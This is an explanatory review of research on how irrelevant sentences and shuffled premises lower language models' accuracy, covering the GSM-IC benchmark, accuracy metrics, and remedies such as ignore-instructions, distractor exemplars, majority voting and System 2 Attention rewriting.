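# Methods for Making Language Models Less Distracted by Irrelevant Information and Premise Order

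## What distractibility is and how a remedy is scored

Distractibility is the tendency of a large language model to get a problem wrong after someone adds text irrelevant to the answer. A model predicts its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from all the text so far, so anything in the prompt can affect the result. In ordinary use, prompts often contain search results, old messages and the output of other programs alongside the question. In a related weakness, many models that can carry out a deduction fail at it when the same facts and rules appear in a different order.

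*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how one irrelevant sentence can change a model's answer to a school math problem. In the original problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The paper adds a sentence before the question saying that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. The answer is still 24, but a model that had solved the original problem subtracted six from 20 and answered 14. With a prompt that called for a Python program, the output was 12.

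The inserted sentence is a distractor, meaning text added to a problem that does not change its correct answer. The clean input is the same problem without the distractor. Distractibility is how much a model's accuracy falls when distractors are added to problems it can otherwise solve. Some distractors are stray documents or unrelated chat logs. Others are written to resemble the information that the question needs, and *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) calls these hard negative distractors.

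Premises are the facts and rules in a problem from which the solver has to deduce the answer. They are in proof order when a reader can use each one on reaching it, as in "A is true; if A then B; if B then C." If the two rules are swapped, C still follows, but the reader can't use "if B then C" on reaching it and has to come back to it after deriving B.

### How the errors arise

Models often include the distractor's number in the calculation. In an example from Shi and colleagues, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When the problem also mentioned that her mother's monthly rent is $10, the model subtracted the rent too and got $66. Jessica's case is odder because the 14 does not come from the father's age, which appears in the written solution only after the mistake.

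Models reason worse when premises are shuffled because they tend to apply rules in the order given. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chains of nonsense rules ("If fum, then wozz") and accepted a proof only if every step was valid. When the next rule needed a fact the model had not yet derived, the model often stated the fact anyway, and at other times declared the conclusion unprovable.

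Kendall's tau measures how closely each shuffle of the rules follows the order of the proof. It is 1 for proof order, −1 for the exact reverse and near 0 for an order unrelated to the proof. On problems with twelve rules, GPT-4-turbo gave valid proofs 96.5% of the time in proof order and between 76% and 84.5% of the time in four other orders. For Google's PaLM 2-L, the share of attempts that failed because the model invented a fact rose from 8.5% in proof order to 30% in the reverse. Adding irrelevant rules widened the performance gap between orders.

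Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school maths problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. A random reordering would probably lower accuracy less, because a script tried orderings until one made a model fail, and the annotators could start their rewriting from that ordering.

Some of this sensitivity has a plausible source in soft attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. A model contains many attention heads. Each head gives every position p so far a score s_p and turns the scores into weights:

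α_p = exp(s_p) / Σ_q exp(s_q)

It then adds up the content of all positions in proportion to those weights. Every weight is above zero and together they sum to 1, so a distractor always receives some weight, which leaves less for the rest of the text.

Consistent with this picture, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the raw score of "Berlin" as the next word, although the added sentence proposes no other capital. In a small set of attention heads, attention moved from the question to the added sentence. Most of the drop in Berlin's score came from a weaker contribution by the question. They examined five small models, the newest from 2024, so it is unclear how far this account applies to current systems.

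Many remedies work through exemplars or through the chain of thought. An exemplar is a solved problem placed in the prompt before the one the model must answer. In an exemplar from Shi and colleagues, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and together they have 12. A second version adds that Liz has 4 peaches but leaves the solution unchanged, which demonstrates how to ignore a distractor. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and either a worked exemplar or the phrase "Let's think step by step" will elicit it. The model can use this reasoning to set a distractor aside explicitly, but because it predicts all later text partly from the reasoning, an early mistake can carry through to the end.

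### How Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC

Jessica's problem comes from GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), which Shi and colleagues built from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They drew 1,000 problems at random from the GSM8K training set and kept 100 that at least one of the prompting methods under study could solve. Sixty take two reasoning steps, and the rest take up to seven.

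Each example in GSM-IC is one of the 100 problems plus one sentence from a template. The sentence may be related to the problem's topic or unrelated ("The shoe size of Ada is 7"). The name in the sentence may be new or may overlap with a character in the problem, as in "Jeanne's neighbor". The number may be in range, meaning within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or out of range. Eight templates, ten names and eight numbers per problem would make 64,000 examples. The actual count is 58,052, presumably because some templates have no blank for a name or a number.

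The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answer. When an added sentence made a pronoun ambiguous, they reworded the question. For example, they changed "she" to "Kim" when the added sentence mentioned Kim's mother. To limit costs, they ran their experiments on a random sample of 4,000 examples, which still covers all 100 base problems.

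The problems are easy by design. Codex, the OpenAI model that Shi and colleagues used most, solved 95 of the 100 clean problems with one chain-of-thought exemplar. A problem entered the set only if at least one method solved it, so luck probably raises clean accuracy a little, and any rewording could undo that. Part of the measured drop may therefore have nothing to do with the irrelevant information.

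### Scores for models and for remedies

Micro accuracy is the share of all test problems that a method answers correctly. Macro accuracy is the share of base problems that it answers correctly under every distractor tried on them. Normalised accuracy is either figure divided by the method's accuracy on the clean base problems. Codex with the plain apple exemplar had a micro accuracy of 72.4% and a macro accuracy of 6.0%. Its accuracy on the clean base problems was 95.0%, so its normalised micro accuracy is 72.4 / 95.0, or 76.2%.

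Macro accuracy depends heavily on how many variants each problem has, so the 6% is less devastating than it looks. The sample of 4,000 has about 40 variants per problem. A model that got each variant right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, would get all 40 right only about 13% of the time. Codex's macro accuracy is 6% on the whole sample, but 11% on distractors with in-range numbers and 19% on those with out-of-range numbers, since each subset has fewer variants per problem. Macro accuracies from benchmarks with different numbers of variants per problem are therefore not comparable.

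Normalised accuracy can rank one model above another that solves more problems. A second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, solved 68.4% of the distracted problems, fewer than Codex, but its normalised score is higher, at 85.4%, because it had solved only 80% of the clean ones.

Judging a remedy takes a further reference point, the oracle accuracy, which is accuracy after someone has removed the distractor by hand. In GSM-IC this is just accuracy on the base problems. The recovered share is then

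(accuracy with the remedy − distracted accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − distracted accuracy)

Kukreja and colleagues report the same quantity as "recovery". In a hypothetical case where oracle accuracy is 90% and distracted accuracy is 60%, a remedy that raises accuracy to 75% recovers 15 of the 30 lost points, so the recovered share is one half.

Oracle accuracy is only an approximate ceiling. A remedy that improves the model at the task in general, such as a majority vote over several sampled answers, can raise the recovered share above 100%. This share is also unreliable when the loss is small. If distracted accuracy in the example were 88%, a chance gain of one point would count as recovering half the loss.

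The clean-input loss is how much a remedy lowers accuracy on problems without a distractor. Suppose the invented remedy also lowers accuracy on clean problems from 90% to 88%. If a fraction p of problems contain a distractor, the remedy gains 15p points and loses 2(1 − p), so it raises overall accuracy when p exceeds 2/17, or about 12%. Someone whose prompts are nearly always clean would do better without the remedy.

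### How distractible the models of 2026 are

How much a distractor lowers accuracy depends mostly on what it looks like. Meaningless filler barely changes the best models' average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before benchmark questions, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. A passage that seems to belong to the problem lowers accuracy far more. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added one such passage, typically 37 words long, to each of 60 graduate microeconomics problems and gave them to 38 models. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points on average, from about 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, which makes it harder for outsiders to check that the passages are irrelevant. Lee and colleagues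 tested models from 2025 and found relative drops from under 10% to about 80%.

Average accuracy can also stay steady while results on individual questions change considerably. After a correction for sampling noise, GPT-5.5's success rate fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, on the 10% of questions where the pseudo-words did the most harm, and Mistral Large 3's fell by as much as 53. Other questions became easier, so the averages barely changed. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), distractors turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Some answers would change on any rerun, even without distractors.

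It is unclear whether reasoning before answering helps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a low level of reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability. Akimitsu detected no protective effect. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference well within the statistical error.

Premise order seems to matter much less to large models than it did in 2024. In *Competence-Based Evaluation*, reshuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Small open models are more sensitive to order. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested five of them, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts that held several maths problems at once. Shuffling the statements within each problem lowered average accuracy by 13.2 points, and mixing them across problems lowered it by 34.4. However,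 size alone does not determine how easily a model is distracted. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 still solved every deduction with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had dropped to 65% at 64 rules.

Few measurements exist for models from the second half of 2026. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with five kinds of filler text. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 88%, with no significant difference between any two kinds, but this comparison doesn't show how far accuracy falls from a clean input. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) does include a clean baseline. Documents that lacked the answer reduced the model's factual accuracy by 30 to 40% in relative terms, and by 10% after its developers had trained it on such cases. The developers ran this test on their own base model, which had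 not yet been trained as a chat assistant. There seem to be no published figures comparing clean and distracted accuracy for the leading commercial models of that period.

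## Instructions, worked examples and majority votes

The easiest remedies for distractibility leave the model and the problem unchanged. They add an instruction or a worked example to the prompt, or have the model answer several times. Shi and colleagues tested three such remedies on their sample of 4,000 GSM-IC problems. Most of the results come from Codex (code-davinci-002) and a few from text-davinci-003. Both are OpenAI models from 2022, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain. They are still useful because later researchers have mostly tested one remedy at a time, on problems and models that differ from test to test.

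### The three remedies on GSM-IC

The instruction comes at the top of the prompt, before the exemplar, and has two sentences: "Solve grade school math problems" and "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The researchers also tried the first sentence alone and saw no significant improvement, so the gain comes from the second. They give no figures for this check.

The exemplar is the apple problem that includes the sentence "Liz has 4 peaches." Its solution leaves the 4 unused, with no explanation of why.

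The vote, which researchers call self-consistency, relies on the randomness in how a model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and Shi and colleagues ran every test without a vote this way. For the vote they raised the temperature to 0.7, sampled 20 solutions to each problem, and kept only the final answers. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the answer returned is

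ŷ = argmax_y Σ_i 1[y_i = y]

where y_i is the answer in sample i, and 1[y_i = y] equals 1 if that answer is y and 0 otherwise. An answer wins if it has more votes than any other, even if it has fewer than half. Shi and colleagues broke ties at random.

They combined the remedies with four kinds of prompt: the chain-of-thought prompt with one exemplar, the phrase "Let's think step by step" without an exemplar, a prompt that called for a Python program, and least-to-most prompting. In least-to-most prompting, the exemplar's solution first lists smaller questions and then answers them in order. In the apple problem, these questions are how many apples Anna has and how many the two girls have together.

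Breaking a problem into smaller questions also creates a new risk, because a distractor can change the questions themselves. In one GSM-IC problem, an $8 bar of soap lasts Maria two months, and the task is to find what she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. The model's first smaller question became how much Maria spends on soap every 10 months, and its final answer was $960.

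The table gives Codex's accuracy in percent. For distracted problems, the first figure is micro accuracy and the one in brackets is macro accuracy.

| Prompt | Clean input | Distracted | With instruction | With distractor exemplar | With both | With vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 (6.0) | 77.8 (15.0) | 76.8 (14.0) | 78.1 (17.0) | 88.1 (30.0) |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 (18.0) | 80.6 (25.0) | 80.7 (28.0) | 82.8 (28.0) | 93.4 (45.0) |
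| Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 (5.0) | 56.7 (6.0) | 62.2 (9.0) | 63.2 (12.0) | 74.6 (13.0) |
| "Step by step", no exemplar | 44.0 | 29.0 (1.0) | 30.5 (1.0) | – | – | 64.3 (1.0) |

With the chain-of-thought prompt, distractors lowered Codex's score by 22.6 points. The instruction recovered 5.4 of those points, or 24%. The distractor exemplar recovered 19%, the two together 25%, and the majority vote 69%. The instruction and the exemplar seem to help in much the same way, since using both recovered barely more than the instruction alone. With the other two prompts that have an exemplar, the combination did slightly better than either part.

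The one-point gap between the instruction and the exemplar is too small to rank them. All 4,000 problems are variants of the same 100, so errors are correlated and chance differences are larger than the sample size suggests. When the model wrote programs, the ranking reversed, with the exemplar gaining 7.8 points and the instruction 2.3. Seeing a finished program with no variable for the irrelevant detail, Liz's peaches, may help the model.

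Codex seems to have learned something fairly general from the exemplar. The exemplar's distractor introduces a new character, Liz, but with the chain-of-thought prompt the gain was larger on distractors that named a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem (5.3 points) than on those with an unconnected name (3.6). It was also larger on distractors close to the problem's topic (7.1 points) than on unrelated ones (2.0). The exemplar helped much less on longer problems. It raised accuracy from 73.5% to 79.8% on two-step problems, but only from 70.8% to 72.4% on longer ones. Accuracy on the longer problems was 76.0% with the instruction. The exemplar may have helped more on two-step problems because it is one itself, although least-to-most prompting gained about three points on both groups with the same exemplar.

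The instruction was no more effective on text-davinci-003, although OpenAI had trained that model to follow instructions better. With chain of thought, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.3%, which recovered 25% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant information. With least-to-most prompting, it rose from 76.3% to 76.7%.

The vote's large gains are hard to attribute to reduced distraction alone, because voting improves arithmetic in general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on ordinary GSM8K problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. In the last row of the table, the vote raised accuracy on distracted problems to 64.3%, well above the 44.0% on clean inputs without the vote, for a recovered share of 235%. But the vote also raised clean accuracy, to 76.0%. A fairer comparison uses the vote on both clean and distracted problems, where distractors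 still lower accuracy by 11.7 points, down from 15.0 without the vote.

With the chain-of-thought prompt, the vote did make the model less distractible. Clean accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 96.0%, while the loss to distractors fell from 22.6 points to 7.9. With least-to-most prompting, the loss also fell, from 16.5 points to 5.6. Shi and colleagues report no results for a vote combined with the instruction or the distractor exemplar, so it is unclear whether adding either would have removed any of the remaining errors.

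### Clean problems, extra exemplars and long passages

Telling a model that it may ignore information could lead it to ignore facts it needs. Shi and colleagues tested for this on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems made by varying existing ones, and concluded that neither the instruction nor the worked example containing irrelevant information lowers accuracy.

The figures mostly support this. With chain of thought, the instruction changed accuracy from 60.3% to 58.8% on GSM8K and from 77.6% to 78.7% on SVAMP. With the distractor exemplar, accuracy was 59.3% and 79.1%. On 1,000 problems, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the drop on GSM8K could easily be chance. If the drop is real, the instruction loses 1.5 points on clean problems and gains 5.4 on problems with distractors, so it raises overall accuracy only when more than about 22% of problems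 contain a distractor.

SVAMP is also an imperfect test of performance without irrelevant information, because its makers created some problems by asking a different question about the same facts, which probably leaves some of those facts unused. That would help explain why the largest improvement in this check, from 77.3% to 80.0%, occurred on SVAMP when the distractor exemplar was added to the program prompt.

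More exemplars are not always better. Shi and colleagues compared their single exemplar, a problem about apples, with a set of four that earlier researchers had found to work best on GSM8K. None of the four was designed to teach the model about distractors.

| Exemplars | Instruction | GSM8K | GSM-IC, two steps | GSM-IC, more than two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 60.3 | 73.6 | 70.8 |
| 4 | no | 66.3 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
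| 1 | yes | 58.8 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| 4 | yes | 66.5 | 79.2 | 70.6 |

Using four exemplars instead of one raised accuracy by 6.0 points on GSM8K but lowered it by 1.4 points on the longer distracted problems, or by 5.4 points when the prompt also contained the instruction. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the model follows the exemplars too closely. The comparison can't establish this, because the four exemplars also differ from the apple problem in difficulty, and some take more steps to solve. On the whole distracted sample, the four-exemplar prompt does worse only when it includes the instruction. Without the instruction, its gain on two-step problems outweighs its loss on the longer ones, and its overall accuracy works out at about 74.6%, against 72.4% for the single exemplar.

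GSM-IC adds an artificial sentence to a short problem, whereas many real documents are full of facts that a given question doesn't need. To test a more realistic case, the researchers used football passages from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. A passage lists the scoring plays of a game, and a question might ask for the combined length of the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass. The instruction raised Codex's accuracy from 67.4% to 68.9% with chain of thought and from 73.4% to 74.4% with least-to-most prompting. For text-davinci-003, the gains were 1.7 and 2.6 points. All four gains are small, and we can't tell what share of the lost accuracy they recover without results on passages cut down to the relevant plays.

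### The instruction on later models

The instruction has helped later models less, partly because they already score higher on GSM-IC and have less room to improve. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) includes a small test on GSM-IC without worked examples in the prompt. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant content raised GPT-3.5 from 80.5% to 84.5% and GPT-4o mini from 91.5% to 93.0%. Every score on the grade-school problems in that paper is a multiple of half a point, which suggests samples of 200. If so, GPT-4o mini gained only three problems, which could be due to chance. The test also has no baseline on problems without irrelevant content, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy lost to distraction the instruction recovered.

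The same paper contains a theorem about a setting in which no instruction could help. A specially constructed transformer (the type of network behind language models) treats the words of a prompt as the weights of a smaller network, which approximates a smooth mathematical function. With a well-chosen prompt, the error shrinks towards zero as the prompt gets longer. But adding a few random tokens to the end keeps the expected error on the hardest functions above a fixed constant, whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

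Under the theorem, then, no wording could neutralise the extra tokens. The measured gains are compatible with this, because the theorem describes one hand-built network and random tokens, while GPT-3.5 learned from ordinary text and GSM-IC's distractors are ordinary sentences. For the same reason, the theorem reveals little about how instructions affect real models.

However, *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) found that the instruction brought no consistent improvement with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat. Lee and colleagues included prompting among the four remedies they compared on models from 2025.

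There seems to be no published test of whether the instruction makes a model discard facts that look irrelevant but aren't. GSM8K is a weak check on this, since most of the facts in a school maths problem are needed to solve it. A better test would pair each problem that contains a distractor with a nearly identical version in which that sentence does change the answer. In Lucy's problem, for instance, the second version could say that her mother's $10 rent comes out of Lucy's account. A model that had only learned to skip sentences about relatives would do well on GSM-IC but fail the second version.

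### Distractor exemplars on later models

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the most direct later test of worked examples containing distractors, found no benefit from them. The paper introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of school maths problems that each contain a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. All the models tested lost accuracy on GSM-NoOp, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini lost more than 65%.

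The researchers then changed the eight exemplars in the prompt. In one condition, all eight were solved versions of the test question with different values and without the misleading clause, so the model only had to repeat the same steps. For the main models in this comparison, accuracy stayed within a standard deviation of its previous level. A few models that were weaker on ordinary problems did much better, and the researchers don't explain why.

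In the other condition, the eight exemplars came from different GSM-NoOp questions, so each showed a solution that ignored an irrelevant clause. This is Shi and colleagues' remedy with eight exemplars instead of one. Llama-3-8B's accuracy did not change, and Phi-3's fell slightly.

The result may differ from the one with Codex because the distractors are of a different kind. Most of GSM-IC's added sentences mention someone who isn't in the original problem, such as a neighbour or a stranger, and one example may be enough to teach a model to ignore such people. The clause about small kiwis describes the objects that Oliver is counting. No simple rule about names or topics would exclude it, so the model has to work out that size doesn't affect a count. The two models are also much smaller than Codex, and a larger one might learn more from the same examples.

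*GSM-Symbolic* claims that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change, and this claim has drawn criticism for its statistics. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect for only 8. It also found that the new problems tend to have larger numbers than the originals, which partly or fully explains the decline in several cases. A loss of more than 65%, however, is hard to attribute to larger numbers. The exemplar results are more vulnerable to statistical criticism because they rest on comparisons between close scores.

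Distractor exemplars can also lower accuracy on clean problems. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced some exemplars in a prompt with altered ones whose answers were still correct, then asked ordinary questions. For maths, they added irrelevant quantities. An exemplar that adds 7 marbles to 4 might also give the marbles' weight, with the answer still 11. For logic problems, they added irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises. They tested Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, which include open models from 2026.

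Accuracy on the clean questions fell. The damage was worse for smaller models and harder tasks, and it grew with the fraction of exemplars that had been altered. To describe it, Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of exemplar i on a set of questions Q as

ΔR_Q(D, i) = R_Q(D without i) − R_Q(D)

where D is the whole set of exemplars and R_Q(D) is the model's error rate on Q with those exemplars in the prompt. A correct exemplar has negative usefulness if removing it would lower the error rate.

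Their explanation is that a model uses the exemplars to infer what kind of question is coming as well as how to solve it. If a fraction ρ of the exemplars contain distractors, the prompt gives weight ρ to questions with distractors and 1 − ρ to clean ones. As ρ rises, the model adapts more to questions with distractors and does worse on clean ones. This could happen because it starts to treat needed facts as irrelevant. The result doesn't show that this is the cause, but it is the closest evidence in the recent literature of the danger of ignoring too much.

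Shi and colleagues found no such loss with Codex, which was given one exemplar. The results are compatible, given the finding that the harm is greatest in small models, but the Codex result would need checking before being applied to a small open model. Since the harm grows with the fraction of exemplars altered, a prompt with mostly clean exemplars is probably safer.

In several other tests, models given ordinary worked examples still lost a lot of accuracy when distractors were added. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated puzzles about quantities that depend on each other. For example, there might be one more supermarket of one kind than of another. The prompt included five worked examples and a background section that stated the relevant dependencies. On five-step puzzles, GPT-4.1 got every step right in 26% of solutions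 with one distractor, but only 2% with fifteen. For xAI's Grok-3-Beta, the share fell from 43% to 19%.

The starting scores are low partly because the scoring is strict, since final answers were correct more often than the steps. The puzzles also use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 16 counts as 1, and this may cause some errors. The exemplars and background clearly weren't enough to prevent errors, but they may have helped a good deal, as there was no run without them for comparison.

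*DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) reports similar losses in Bangla. It tested open models, with five worked exemplars in the prompt, on maths problems containing an average of 2.7 distractors each. The accuracy of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 76.8% to 54.3% on one set and from 72.3% to 48.7% on another. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 fell by 40.7 points on the second set. Qwen 3 models, which reason at length before answering, lost 14 to 20 points. The hardest distractors were quantities of the same kind of object that belonged to someone else, with error rates between 46% and 94% depending on the model. These resemble Liz's peaches more than the small kiwis, so an exemplar like Shi and colleagues' might have helped.

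Distractors also affect larger commercial models. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), two distractors lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and of DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. On other tasks, distractors do little harm, so a remedy has little accuracy to recover. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, most of the open models stayed stable on a four-step deduction with 32 irrelevant rules in the prompt.

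### When a majority vote fails

Even the best combination in Shi and colleagues' experiments, least-to-most prompting with a vote, answered every variant correctly for only 45 of the 100 base problems. Chain of thought did so for 30. At least one of the 20 sampled answers was correct for 99.7% of the distracted problems, but the vote often failed to pick the correct answer.

Getting at least one correct answer in 20 samples is easy. If each sample independently has only a 25% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. Winning the vote is harder, because the correct answer has to be the most common one. How likely that is depends on whether the wrong answers match each other.

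Distractors can make wrong answers agree. In Lucy's problem, the chain-of-thought, least-to-most and program prompts all produced the same wrong balance of $66 because the rent was subtracted. In Jessica's problem, the same three prompts produced 14, 2 and 12. These are single answers from different prompts, not repeated samples from one prompt, but they show that wrong answers can either agree or differ.

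Suppose that 40% of samples give Lucy's correct balance of $76. If all the others give $66, the correct answer wins a vote among 20 samples only about 19% of the time. If the others are split evenly among twelve different wrong balances, it wins more than 90% of the time. In both cases, $76 is almost certain to appear among the 20 samples.

Macro accuracy counts a base problem as solved only if the model solves every variant of it. With chain of thought and a vote, Codex got 11.9% of the 4,000 problems wrong, or about 476. These errors all fell in the 70 base problems that it failed to solve consistently, or roughly 7 among the 40 or so variants of each. Under least-to-most prompting, there were about 264 errors in 55 base problems, or 5 each. If the same number of errors had been spread at random, macro accuracy would have been much lower, at under 1% with chain of thought and about 7% with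 least-to-most prompting.

So on a typical unreliable problem, the majority answer is right with most distractors and wrong with only a handful, presumably those that lead many samples to the same mistake. A random distractor would rarely cause a wrong answer, but someone who could choose the distractor could cause one on more than half of the problems.

More samples don't fix this, because when a wrong answer is the most likely one, each further sample makes it more likely to win the vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* correctly explains that a correct answer with a probability of 30% can still win if the wrong answers are diverse, but it also wrongly states that accuracy always improves with more samples. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 samples with that of a single sample. For small models on hard science questions, the vote had lower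 expected accuracy on most problems.

The same paper tested whether agreement among only a few samples, or the model's uncertainty about each token in them, could predict which problems would benefit from a vote. Neither signal identified those problems. Agreement is a poor guide because samples can agree on the same mistake, as Lucy's problem illustrates.

Models that reason at length before answering may be more prone to this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew 74,944 samples on five benchmarks from models whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Part of this effect could come from the models failing on different problems when they reason, but it persisted in all nine comparisons that restricted each mode to the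 problems it got wrong. On open-ended questions, the models produced 43% to 65% as many distinct answers with reasoning as without.

Althoubi's result concerns wrong answers in general and may not hold for those caused by a distractor. If it does, a majority vote would recover less of the lost accuracy in a current reasoning model than it did in Codex, and a unanimous vote would be weaker evidence that the distractor had done no harm.

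Because the right solution was often among a few samples, Shi and colleagues hoped for a better way of choosing among them. Althoubi tested one obvious option, giving more weight to answers in which the model is more confident, in 280 combinations of weighting method, benchmark and model. None beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons, and weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. The model's confidence can even mislead, because in some models a high probability for the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off but with wrong ones when it was on. A vote of 20 also requires about 20 times as much generated text as a single answer, which is hard to justify if the samples mostly repeat the same mistakes.

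## Having the model rewrite its context before answering

Instructions, exemplars and votes all leave the distractor in the prompt. Removing it by hand gives the oracle accuracy, but a person has to find it first. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, researchers at Meta, have the model find and remove it instead. The name comes from a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They compare System 1 to a model's built-in attention, and System 2 to having the model write out what matters.

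### The two steps

The method calls the same model twice. If x is the original prompt and P(x) is that prompt inside an instruction to extract the relevant parts, then

x′ = LLM(P(x))

y = LLM(x′)

where x′ is the rewritten prompt and y is the answer. The model needs no extra training. The second call receives only x′, so the answer can't depend on anything that the rewrite leaves out.

For maths problems, Weston and Sukhbaatar instruct the model to extract the part of the text that is "related and useful", with the context under one heading and the question under another. The second heading helps the model retain the question while it copies the context. A rewrite could also put shuffled premises into proof order, but Weston and Sukhbaatar tested only the removal of irrelevant text.

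One example comes from GSM-IC. Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many, and Mary then adds 10 more, so she has 25. The problem also includes an irrelevant sentence about Max having 1000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat treated Max's books as candy and wrote the equation 1000 + 3x + 10 = 3(5) + 10. It then dropped a minus sign, divided 985 by 3 and concluded that Mary has 328 pieces. When asked to rewrite the problem first, the model copied it without the sentence about Max. In a second call, it multiplied 3 by 5, added 10 and answered 25.

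### Why deletion might work better than attention

Weston and Sukhbaatar argue that distractibility is inherent in soft attention, which gives some weight to every token in the prompt. They also point out that models tend to repeat words and topics that have already appeared. In one example, a prompt asked in which city San Jose's mayor Sam Liccardo was born, after two sentences about Saratoga and its parks. LLaMA-2-70B-chat and two OpenAI models all answered Saratoga. When the added sentences described Sunnyvale, all three answered Sunnyvale. (The Sunnyvale version did mention that many notable people are born there, which makes the guess a little less absurd.)

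In soft attention, adding irrelevant tokens reduces the weight on a relevant one. If the relevant token scores 5 higher than each of n irrelevant tokens, its weight is e^5 / (e^5 + n), which is 94% when n is 10 but only 13% when n is 1,000. With a score gap of 12, the weight is still 99% when n is 1,000, so a model that learns large enough gaps could ignore irrelevant text almost completely.

The amount of attention a distractor receives also doesn't fully predict how much harm it does. Kukreja and colleagues found that text of the same type as the expected answer attracts strong attention even when it has nothing to do with the question. This fits the Saratoga example, where the question called for a city. But unrelated filler lowered the score of the right answer even though the heads that fetch information from the context gave the filler little attention.

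To trace this effect, the researchers left the filler in the prompt but replaced the middle-layer attention heads' contributions at the last position with the values from a run without the filler. This restored between 41% and 90% of the lost score, depending on the model and the length of the filler. The method is impractical because it requires a clean version of the prompt, and it also removes the benefit of context that does contain the answer. Still, the result suggests a reason to delete irrelevant text before the model answers, since deleted text can't affect the answer through these attention heads or any other part of the model.

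### Results with LLaMA-2-70B-chat

Weston and Sukhbaatar's largest gains came on a version of TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that adds a user's hesitant opinion. The user suggests the correct answer, suggests an incorrect one, or doubts the correct one. In one prompt, the user asks which American actor performs with the band Dogstar, and suggests Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat agreed and added that Depp had been in the band since it formed. After the rewriting step removed the suggestion, the model correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

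The instruction for this task tells the model to extract the unbiased part of the text and leave out the user's opinion. The second call also ends with "Answer in an unbiased way." Weston and Sukhbaatar also tested that sentence without rewriting the context. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as correct.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.8 | 0% |
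| Instruction to be unbiased | 71.7 | 46% |
| Rewrite alongside the original | 74.5 | 61% |
| Rewrite alone | 80.3 | 91% |
| Opinion removed by hand (oracle) | 82.0 | 100% |

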